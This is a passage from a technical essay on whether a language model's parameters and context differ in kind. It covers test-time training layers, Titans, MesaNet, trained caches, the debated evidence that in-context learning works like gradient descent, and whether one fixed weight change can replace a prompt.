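The implicit weight update failed this kind of test, but a test-time training layer passes it, because it stores weights and each update builds on the last. By the functionalist standard used against the temporary-change view, this layer does train a network on its context.

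Familiar layers are special cases of the rule. If $g$ is linear, the result is the delta rule. If the layer also computes every gradient at the initial weights instead of the current ones, the result is linear attention. Softmax attention corresponds to a learner with no weights, which stores its examples and compares them with each query.

Titans, from Google, trains its memory with a more elaborate optimiser. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, since it is large when the network predicts a token's value badly. The memory $M$ changes by

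$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ are numbers that depend on the token. The first term of $S_t$ carries over part of the previous change, so a surprising sentence still affects the memory after its first few words. Engineers call this *momentum* when they train ordinary networks. A separate mechanism makes old contents decay. Titans pairs this memory with attention over a limited window, and Behrouz and colleagues report that it can find facts in contexts of more than two million tokens. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that they released no code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard to reproduce.

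MesaNet replaces the single gradient step with an exact solution. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe a layer that finds, at every token, the linear model with the lowest penalised squared error on all the keys and values so far. It needs only two running totals, $G_t$ for values times keys and $H_t$ for keys times keys, and its output is

$$G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

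where $\Lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. For the two regression pairs, $G$ is 10 and $H$ is 5. With a penalty of 1, the implied weight is 10/6 and the prediction for 3 is 5, which is the ridge regression answer and the Bayesian one. Learned gates let older tokens fade from both totals. At sizes up to a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text at least as well as transformers built on the same design, though it was still worse at recalling specific details from the context.

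The strongest evidence against calling these inner updates "training" comes from Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They trained models from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that each step made the small network worse at predicting values from keys. The language model reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than the 16.43 it reached with the usual sign (perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better). When they gave already trained models extra inner steps, the inner loss fell but performance on the task got worse.

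They attribute this to the slow weights adapting. If a step that used to add $v k^{\top}$ now subtracts it, the slow weights can learn to produce $-v$, which gives the same result. They also proved that when the small network ends in a linear layer, its output equals what its initial last-layer weights produce plus a form of linear attention over the earlier tokens. This is Irie and colleagues' dual form, applied to training within one text.

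These findings undermine the claim that such layers learn by memorising pairs of keys and values. But they support the view that parameters and context differ only in degree, because a layer that stores and updates weights performs a kind of attention.

### Training the model's own MLPs on the prompt

Liu and colleagues did not examine methods whose inner loss is the model's real task. Tandon and colleagues built one of these. Their model reads its context with attention limited to a window of about 8,000 tokens, and after each batch of about 1,000 tokens it trains some of its own MLPs to predict the text it has just read:

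$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\ell_t$ is the usual language-model loss on token $t$. This is the same rule that basic pre-training uses, applied to the user's prompt. If the model writes a long enough reply, it also trains on its own output.

Only MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change, and each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pre-training. Pre-training also has to prepare the model for the updates by minimising the loss after them. In a small test on models without attention, the updates helped an unprepared model only slightly, while a prepared model did almost as well as one with full attention.

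With 3 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, the method predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and at the longest length it was 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recall, finding a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a person who remembers the ideas in a lecture but not its first word. The MLPs compress the context as weights compress training text, so they lose exact details.

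*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to existing language models, treating the last matrix of an ordinary MLP as fast weights. The model processes each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrix, then adds to that matrix the outer products of the MLP's internal activations and a target containing information about the next token. After further training to adapt it to these updates, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

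The same matrix then holds facts from both pre-training and the current document, added together as in Hinton and Plaut's network. Nobody could tell from an entry alone which part is parameter and which part is context, although someone with a copy of the original matrix could separate the two by subtracting it.

Later work in 2026 mostly changes the target of the updates. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's internal vector for the next token as the target, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the query.

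### One scale of update frequencies

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) give the most general statement of the third view in *Nested Learning*. They argue that a network's layers and the optimiser that trains it are "fundamentally the same concepts" at different levels of one system. In their framework, each component stores a compressed record of its *context flow*, the inputs it receives. These inputs are tokens for attention and gradients for an optimiser.

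Their simplest comparison is between linear attention and momentum:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \eta\, \nabla L(W_{t-1})$$

Linear attention stores its context in a matrix, which is a running total of the outer products of values and keys. Gradient descent changes a model's weights by a running total of gradients. For a linear layer, each gradient is the outer product of an error and an input, so the two update rules have the same form. On this view, pre-training is a kind of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set.

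Components differ in their *update frequency*, the number of times they change per data point. In a deployed transformer, Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite frequency and the MLPs a frequency of zero. To show that the two can otherwise be nearly the same, they replace an MLP, simplified to one matrix, with linear attention whose starting matrix is learned in training. Both blocks multiply their input by a matrix shaped by pre-training, and the only difference is that the linear attention's matrix keeps changing as the model reads.

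The framework counts a component as a learner if its update is a gradient step on some loss. This condition is too weak, because any sequence of changes meets it, as the room temperature example showed. Update frequency is a better basis for the view, since anyone can measure it by watching which stored numbers change and when.

Behrouz and colleagues also use the framework to design new architectures. They replace a transformer's MLPs with a series of MLPs that update at different rates, so that the fast ones adapt quickly and the slow ones retain information for longer. Their model Hope combines these MLPs with a layer that learns its own update rule. They report promising results on language modelling and on learning new material over time.

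### Trained caches in ordinary transformers

An ordinary transformer with frozen weights also allows something between a prompt and a fine-tune. Prefix tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), places extra keys and values before the real ones in every layer and trains them by gradient descent. The model attends to them as it would to earlier tokens, but they need not correspond to any text.

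*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) rewrites this as a change to the attention layer's output. If 30% of a query's attention goes to the prefix, the output is 70% of what it would have been without the prefix, plus 30% of an average of the prefix's values. This closely resembles an adapter, a small trained module that engineers insert into a network and normally count among its parameters.

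Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, used prefix tuning to teach a model to reason. Training can start from the cache of keys and values that the model produces when it reads a few worked examples. Before any training steps, using this cache is ordinary in-context learning. Each step then moves the keys and values further from those the examples produced, and no particular step turns the context into parameters.

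On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a trained cache scored 41.9%, higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Its answers were also 34% shorter than those of the fully fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a trained cache scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best prompt of worked examples. On the harder AIME mathematics competition, a trained cache made no difference and fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their limit of 4,096 tokens of reasoning was too short for those problems.

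They also proved that neither LoRA nor a prefix is always more flexible. When LoRA changes a layer's value matrix, the number of new directions it can add to the values is limited by its rank and by the variety in the input. If a prompt's vectors span five dimensions, LoRA can add at most five directions, whatever its rank. A prefix of 64 vectors can add 64 directions if the space has room for them, but LoRA can add more if its rank is above 64 and the input is varied enough.

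Gupta and colleagues call their method a "middle path" between learning in context and learning in weights. The cache occupies the same place as a prompt, but like weights, it is trained by gradient descent and stays the same across conversations.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What changes | Rule | How long it lasts | Queries affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Keys and values in the cache | The frozen weights compute them from each token | Until the context ends | Those that follow in the same context |
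| Linear attention | One matrix per attention head | Add value times key | One sequence | Later ones in the sequence |
| Test-time training layer, Titans | Weights of a small network | Gradient step on predicting values from keys | One sequence, with decay in Titans | Later ones in the sequence |
| MesaNet | Two running totals | Add the new token, then solve a regression | One sequence, with gradual forgetting | Later ones in the sequence |
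| End-to-end test-time training | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Gradient step on next-token loss for each batch | One sequence | Those after the current batch |
| Prefix tuning, ReasonCACHE | Keys and values in every layer | Gradient descent on a training set | Until someone removes the prefix | All that run with the prefix |
| Fine-tuning | Stored weights | Gradient descent on a training set | Until further training | All |
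| Momentum | The optimiser's record of gradients | Add the new gradient | One training run | None directly, as it only affects later weight updates |

Limiting fast weights to one sequence is a design choice. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, resets them to their trained starting values before each new sequence. Without the reset, they would carry information from one sequence into the next.

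A method can resemble a prompt in one column and fine-tuning in another. A trained cache resembles a prompt in what it changes and fine-tuning in every other column. End-to-end test-time training changes MLP weights by gradient descent, as fine-tuning can, but the changes last only as long as a prompt. Drawing a single line between parameters and context would require deciding which column matters most.

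### Whether a difference of degree can separate two kinds

The obvious objection is that two things on a continuum can still be very different, as noon and midnight are. According to Behrouz and colleagues, attention and MLPs in a deployed transformer are at opposite ends of the scale, with nothing in between. They compare such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who has old memories and is aware of the present but cannot form new long-term memories. Such amnesia suggests two kinds of memory as much as it suggests one scale, and the Titans paper describes human memory as "a confederation of systems" with different functions.

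The best version of the objection is about control rather than speed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes fast weights as memory for one sequence, while the slow parameters determine how the model writes and uses that memory. In the systems described here, the fast weights do not rewrite the slow ones, so even a network that trains itself on every token has a fixed table and a changing state. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents another memory of this type, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training" because typically nothing the model learned carries over once the system clears the memory.

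This difference in control affects what each kind of change can achieve. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict flips of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The new task has only two possible coins, so an ideal predictor would start by splitting its probability between their two biases. But when the network starts from an even spread, any series of flips leads to a distribution with a single peak, so no ordinary prompt can give it the right starting point. Trained prefixes improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. Fine-tuning can do more because it changes how the network updates after each flip.

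A defender of the third view can reply that whether something counts as control also depends on the level. The slow weights control the fast weights, but they are also part of the state that the training program acts on. They are a rule at one level and data at another, like the table on a universal machine's tape.

This reply explains why no single boundary fits every architecture, but it does not explain away the coin example. Within one network, changing the slower level can make the network learn from evidence in ways that writing to the faster level cannot. In an ordinary transformer with no trained cache, the slower level is the weights and the faster level is the context, so parameters and context still differ in what a change to them can do, as well as in how long the change lasts.

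## Do trained language models run gradient descent on their prompts?

Transformers can carry out gradient descent, and transformers trained only on regression problems do something close to it. But nobody has yet shown that a language model trained on ordinary text does so when it reads a prompt. The best-known evidence in favour is a set of comparisons from 2022, but untrained networks later scored about as well on them. Later experiments also found that prompts and fine-tuning have different effects inside language models. However, there are signs that larger models adjust more after surprising text, as they would under gradient descent.

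Researchers have made two claims about gradient descent in language models. One is that putting examples in a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them. The other is that the model contains a much smaller learner, such as a linear model, which its layers improve by gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues' results concern a small learner, while most of the evidence against gradient descent concerns fine-tuning.

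### The case for implicit fine-tuning

The claim about fine-tuning comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They removed the softmax from attention, so that its output for a token with query vector $u$ became

$$\Big[\, W_V X (W_K X)^{\top} + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^{\top} \Big]\, u$$

The columns of $X$ are the token vectors of the query, and each $x_i$ is the vector of a token in the examples. Without examples, only the term containing $X$ remains. Dai and colleagues treat that term as the initial weights and the sum as a change to them. Each item in the sum is a value times a key, just as each item in the dual form of a trained layer is an error signal times an input. They therefore call the values *meta-gradients* and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

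This analogy is loose. The model computes the "initial weights" from the query's own text, so they are not among its stored weights. The formula also doesn't require the value vectors, which play the role of error signals, to measure how far a prediction was from its target.

The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. Four were for judging the sentiment or subjectivity of sentences, one for sorting news articles by topic, and one for deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They either put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and then gave it the query alone. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as the prompt.

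| Measure of similarity | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention's output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

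The 85.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a method that gets most questions right will also get most of any subset right. The smaller model's accuracy with a prompt averaged 75.5% over the six datasets, only ten points lower. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the model with a prompt corrected 91.8% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, but it also got 92.7% of all the questions right. Fine-tuning raised accuracy there only from 70.5% to 73.9%.

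The cosines are well above those for random changes, but identical changes would give a cosine of 1. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat, because they generally make a model worse. A prompt and fine-tuning both make it better at the same task, so we would expect some similarity between their effects even if they work in different ways.

Dai and colleagues also list properties that prompting and fine-tuning share, such as using the same examples in the same order and directly affecting only keys and values. But they designed the fine-tuning to have these properties, so the properties are not evidence for the claim, although the design does make the comparison fairer.

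As further support, they added a running average of recent values to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average in-context accuracy on another group of six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. They mention that the gain may have a simpler explanation, since the extra term gives more weight to recent tokens and earlier work had found that this helps language models.

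### What untrained networks scored

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found faults in two of the measures. One fault was that the original researchers had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating how it had changed.

Suppose the output without examples is a vector $z$ of length 1. The prompt adds a random vector $r$ to it, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, each with a squared length of 3. In a space with many dimensions, all three vectors are nearly at right angles, so both new outputs have length 2. The changes after rescaling are then

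$$\frac{z + r}{2} - z = \frac{r - z}{2}, \qquad \frac{z + r'}{2} - z = \frac{r' - z}{2}$$

Both changes contain $-z$, so the cosine between them is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. This is higher than both average cosines for attention's output in the table. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other fault was in how the original measure compared attention to the query's tokens. It used the attention scores themselves, which depend heavily on what the model was doing before any change. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the scores.

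They then applied the corrected measures to untrained networks. A network with random weights cannot learn a task from a prompt. If it responds to prompts and fine-tuning in similar ways, the similarity must come from the architecture or the method of measurement. These are the averages over the five datasets they used for this test:

| Network | Similarity of changes in attention's output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
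|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for trained embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fully random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The untrained networks did at least as well as the trained one on the attention output, which directly affects the prediction. The trained network did better on attention scores, so training may create some similarity there, but far less than the original numbers suggested.

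There is also a reason to think that a forward pass cannot reproduce ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works backwards from the final error, so the change to each layer's weights depends on all the layers after it. In a forward pass, each layer's output depends only on the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction *layer causality*.

The researchers tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using the layers after it. They passed each layer's output straight to the model's final readout to predict the next token, and used the error in that prediction to change only that layer. Over all six datasets, the similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention's output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These values are still low, and the researchers could not rule out other causes for the rise, such as this version's larger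 updates.

Their measures also assume that every layer takes its own gradient step on the model's weights. A language model could fail all these tests and still contain a small learner of the kind von Oswald and colleagues described.

### Why the order of the examples matters

If prompting a model with examples is equivalent to training on them by some method, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) uses this as a test. The test is useful because researchers can apply it without knowing which weights the supposed learner would change.

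A gradient step on a whole batch of examples does not depend on their order. Take the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2), which no single weight fits both of, and a weight that starts at 0. If the step adds 0.1 times the sum of each error times its input, the weight becomes 0.7 whichever pair comes first. But language models often give different answers when someone reorders the examples in a prompt. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact equivalence with any whole-batch method, including one that updates only a small learner inside the model.

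It does not rule out gradient descent that uses one example at a time, as Deutch and colleagues pointed out. With the same pairs, that method gives a weight of 0.58 in the order above and 0.66 in the reverse order. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested training with small batches and with Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. They trained LLaMA-7B on eight news-classification examples in ten orders. The model was much more sensitive to order when the examples were in its prompt than when it was trained on them, and the same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

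But the training ran for 200 passes through the examples, and the researchers took their first measurement after 20. Their results show that the effect of order fades as training continues. A prompt presents each example only once, so a single pass, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, would have been a fairer comparison.

Shen and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from each of four datasets, updating either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed a small learner might be. They then counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were the same after fine-tuning as when the model was prompted with the same examples. The overlap was larger between two prompts with the examples in different orders than between a prompt and any of the fine-tuned models.

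Fine-tuning was also less accurate than prompting when examples were scarce. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. The researchers describe the results with 512 examples as comparable to prompting with far fewer.

The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because most pairs of fine-tuned models also overlapped little with each other, except early in training. So two models both known to have used gradient descent would often have failed the same test.

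They also argue that LLaMA's matrices do not look like von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size. This objection applies only to one way of writing the construction, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

The models in these three studies had at most 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. By 2024, the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning had lost its main support, but nobody had thoroughly tested whether language models contain a smaller learner, since Shen and colleagues could try only a few of the places where one might be.

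### Copying and task vectors

Other researchers looked for the parts of a language model that use the examples in a prompt. Nelson Elhage and colleagues first identified *induction heads* in 2021. Attention heads are the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If a story has mentioned "Marta Kowalczyk", an induction head helps the model predict "Kowalczyk" when "Marta" appears again. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning.

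If induction heads were responsible for in-context learning, then in-context learning should consist largely of matching and copying patterns. Copying needs no error signal, and it works even on random sequences of tokens, where there is no rule to learn. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared in small models at the point in training when in-context learning improved, and that removing the heads made in-context learning worse.

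*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from examples. By this measure, removing most attention heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. The paper attributes this to the removals making ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens that the context could help predict.

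Hendel et al. and Todd et al. independently found evidence for task vectors, which Todd et al. called *function vectors*. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find the heads that produce them. Researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, replace the head's output with the recorded average, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. Adding task vectors to a model can make it do the task without any examples.

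A function vector is the same for every query. We would not expect this from gradient descent, because a gradient step on a linear model changes the prediction by an amount that depends on the query's input. The fixed vector suggests that the examples select a task the model can already do.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, especially in larger models. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as they kept the strongest function-vector heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more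 than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

The two mechanisms are still related. Many heads started as induction heads and became function-vector heads during training, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

A more recent experiment suggests that the information about a task is spread across multiple positions in the prompt. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes an attempt to make Llama-3.2-3B switch tasks by transferring activations from a prompt for another task. A probe could identify the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but changing them at a single position never made the model switch, at any of the 28 layers. Changing them at the outputs of all the examples at once succeeded 96% of the time.

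This worked only at about 30% of the network's depth, and only when the two tasks had compatible output formats. Three other small models gave similar results. These results suggest that the model builds up a shared template across the examples, and no single example was necessary. The results may be compatible with function vectors, because making a model do a task when its prompt has no clear examples could be easier than overriding a prompt full of clear examples of a different task.

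### What random labels rule out

Sewon Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels often help about as much as examples with correct ones. This fits the idea that examples select a task, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model contains a small learner that fits a rule to the labels. When labels are random, the products of error and input have no consistent direction, so a gradient step would fit only noise.

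The finding is less of a problem for implicit fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on reviews with random labels could still learn to answer with only "positive" or "negative". The prompt could help in the same way, whether or not it works by gradient descent.

Random labels do not work for every task. Wei and colleagues found that large models follow reversed labels, which the models could not do if they only recognised a familiar task and ignored the labels. The method for finding function vectors also relies on models performing worse when the answers are shuffled. The mapping from inputs to labels therefore matters in some cases, and selecting a known task cannot be the whole explanation.

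### Signs of an error signal

The best behavioural evidence for something like gradient descent comes from grammar. English speakers can say "She handed the guest a towel" or "She handed a towel to the guest". People tend to reuse whichever structure they have just heard, and they do so more when that structure is unusual for the verb, which psychologists call the *inverse frequency effect*. One explanation is that people learn from errors, so a more surprising sentence causes a larger adjustment.

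Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the inverse frequency effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3, using 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of sentences. They measured how the probability of the "to" structure in the second sentence varied with how often the first sentence's verb normally takes that structure. The inverse frequency effect would produce a negative slope. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on the first sentence produced negative slopes, as expected of a method that learns from errors.

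When the first sentence was only in the context, the results depended on model size. GPT-2's slopes were close to zero. When the recipient was a pronoun, as in "handed him a towel", GPT-3's slope was −0.078 after either structure and statistically distinguishable from zero. A slope of that size means the "to" structure would be about 8 percentage points less likely after a verb that always takes it than after one that never does. Llama 2's slopes were all negative, but many were not clearly different from zero. When the recipient was a noun, every model's 95% confidence intervals included zero.

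Zhou and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, at least in larger models. But Bayesian inference can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of nationality and occupation lists, the model gives the first answer only a 26% chance of being a nationality. A nationality would raise the probability of a nationality list by 49 points, while an occupation would lower it by only 17. The more surprising answer has a larger effect even though the model only conditions on fixed probabilities.

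In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They gave a model several sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded its activations at the verb of a further sentence, and averaged these into a vector. They then added the vector while the model read a new sentence with no context. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model towards the structure they came from for every verb. But the shift was larger when that structure was usual for the original verb, which is the opposite of the inverse frequency effect.

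The researchers defined the error as the difference between the verb's usual preference and the structure that occurred. They found a direction in the vectors that matched this error and edited them along it. The edits changed the model's preferences much as error-driven learning would. The vectors therefore contain information about the error, but adding them unedited does not reproduce the context's effect on the model's behaviour.

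Zhou and colleagues limit this conclusion to their method of extracting the vectors, which used only one position in the sentence. They suggest that the missing part of the process may be more like the low-rank weight updates in Dherin and colleagues' theorem. The theorem alone cannot confirm this, because such an update exists for any computation, whether or not that computation involves learning from errors.

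### Comparisons with other learners

Prompting and fine-tuning also affect newer models differently. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the activations of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models when prompted with examples and when fine-tuned on the same examples. The activations were fairly similar near the first and last layers but not in the middle ones, where the researchers expected the models to process the examples as a whole. With four news-classification examples, a Qwen3 model had similar accuracy when prompted (30%) and when fine-tuned (28%). But its *calibration error*, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.13 when prompted and 0.52 when fine-tuned.

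This is further evidence against treating a prompt as ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence on whether a prompt is equivalent to a few gradient steps, because Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned their models until training converged.

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen with two simple classifiers that learned only from the examples in the prompt. One, logistic regression, learns by gradient descent. The other, nearest neighbours, predicts the most common label among the most similar examples. On one news dataset with ten examples, all five methods scored 88% or 89%. On SST2, the classifiers scored 72% and 73%, while the language models scored at least 90%, probably because they could also use what they had learned in training.

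The language models' answers agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression, which Narnoli and Surdeanu take as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbours. But they had chosen the examples for their similarity to the query, so their nearest-neighbour method picked the most common label in the prompt. A version that gave more weight to more similar examples performed almost identically. Such a weighted vote can itself be a gradient step, as Dragutinović and colleagues showed for softmax attention, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

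Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extended the gradient account to prompts that list a model's earlier outputs with a score for each. They proved that attention can combine these outputs in a similar way to REINFORCE, a training method that makes outputs more likely in proportion to their rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In their experiments, several language models shifted towards the outputs with high scores and attended more to them. A model that had only learned that high scores mark good answers would probably do the same.

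In a May 2026 review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* calls the hypothesis that each layer takes one gradient step "still-debated". For language models, the evidence now favours a mixture of mechanisms that recognise tasks, copy patterns and sometimes respond to surprise. None of these experiments found a sequence of gradient steps inside a pretrained language model, but they do not rule one out. Those that examined a model's internals used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they could have missed a small learner in a part of the model they did not examine.

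### What the three views stand to lose

If language models do not run gradient descent on their prompts, that would weaken the view that a prompt is a temporary change of the weights more than it would weaken the other two views. Evidence that prompts work like fine-tuning would have been a reason to prefer this view. Without that evidence, only its weaker claim remains, that a prompt and a change of the weights can have equal effects, and this is compatible with the other two views.

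The view that parameters and context differ only in degree would be weakened less, because its best examples don't depend on what an ordinary transformer does with an ordinary prompt. Those examples are networks that store new weights as they read and caches that engineers train by gradient descent. Supporters of this view would have to stop claiming that reading a prompt already trains today's language models, but they could still compare how long different memories last and how many predictions they affect.

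Finding that language models use gradient descent would not weaken the fixed-rule view, and finding that they don't would not prove it, because fixed weights can carry out gradient descent, Bayesian inference or copying.

The exact identities would also hold, because Dherin and colleagues' theorem applies however the model computes its activations. If researchers traced every step by which a model turned "wi!nd&ow" into "window" and found only copying and task vectors, the theorem would still give a weight change that makes the model output "window" without the examples.

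## Can one fixed weight change replace a prompt?

After fine-tuning, a model uses the same weights for every query, but the implicit weight update that reproduces a prompt's effect differs from query to query. A *static patch* is one fixed weight change that replaces a prompt on all queries. If every prompt had an exact static patch, supporters of the temporary-change view could say that a prompted model behaves like a single unprompted model with different weights. Without an exact patch, the prompted model behaves like a different model for each query.

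In linear attention, a fixed weight change can replace a prompt exactly, as long as engineers add a new parameter to hold it. For ordinary transformers, researchers have produced only approximations. The best are as accurate as a prompt on simple tasks, but most fail when the query is reworded.

### Three queries and one matrix

The earlier example of a rank-one update had a weight matrix $W$ with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and a single query. The first row below gives attention's output for that query and the shift the context caused. Suppose two more queries follow the same context:

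| Output without the context, $a$ | Shift from the context, $\delta$ | What the patch must produce, $W\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The formula for the smallest update gives a different matrix for each row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

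This does not yet rule out a static patch, because a larger change might serve several queries at once. Adding the matrices for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives one that is right for both. But a matrix always sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their results, so it sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the correct result is (0, 1). No matrix gets all three right. The one with the smallest total squared error is

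$$\begin{pmatrix} -2/3 & 4/3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It produces (−2/3, 1), (4/3, 0) and (2/3, 1), and so misses every target by 2/3.

An exact static patch for $W$ exists only if the required change is a linear function of the context-free activation, meaning that a single matrix $M$ satisfies $Ma = W\delta$ for every query. Changing the bias as well would allow a linear function plus a constant. That is enough to fit the three queries here, but a fourth might not fit.

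Softmax attention gives no reason to expect such a pattern. The shift $\delta$ depends on the exponentiated scores between the query and each context token, and on their normalizing total. Dherin and colleagues write that because their update depends on the query, it suggests that a context cannot in general be exactly one fixed update. This dependence is not proof, because their formula gives the smallest patch for each query, which varies even when one larger patch would work for every query. In Innocenti and Achour's extension of the theorem, each token position also has its own update, so a fixed change would have to replace several updates even within a single text.

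Static patches are more promising than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, the condition applies to a single matrix whose output has to match exactly. A change spread over many layers can do more, because an MLP is nonlinear, so its output for (1, 1) can differ from the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Second, research on task vectors suggests that some contexts may shift every query by nearly the same vector. If the shift were exactly the same, adding constants to the biases would replace the context perfectly.

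A good fit on a few queries is weak evidence, however, because a matrix can fit those queries exactly and still be wrong about the next one. GPT-3's activations have 12,288 entries, so some matrix will fit up to 12,288 queries exactly, provided that no activation is a weighted sum of the others.

If no fixed weight change can replace a prompt, the temporary-change view is weakened the most. Its supporters then have to say that a prompt changes the weights differently for each query. The fixed-rule view offers the simpler explanation that the weights stay the same and combine the context with each query differently.

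### Exact conversion for linear attention

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, found a case where one fixed weight change replaces a prompt exactly. They first tried to absorb the prompt into a layer's existing key and value matrices, and showed that this cannot work in general. The new matrices would have to give the right output for every input, but they fail when the input's vectors are all zero. Such an input produces zero keys and values whatever the matrices are, whereas a prompt would still have added something.

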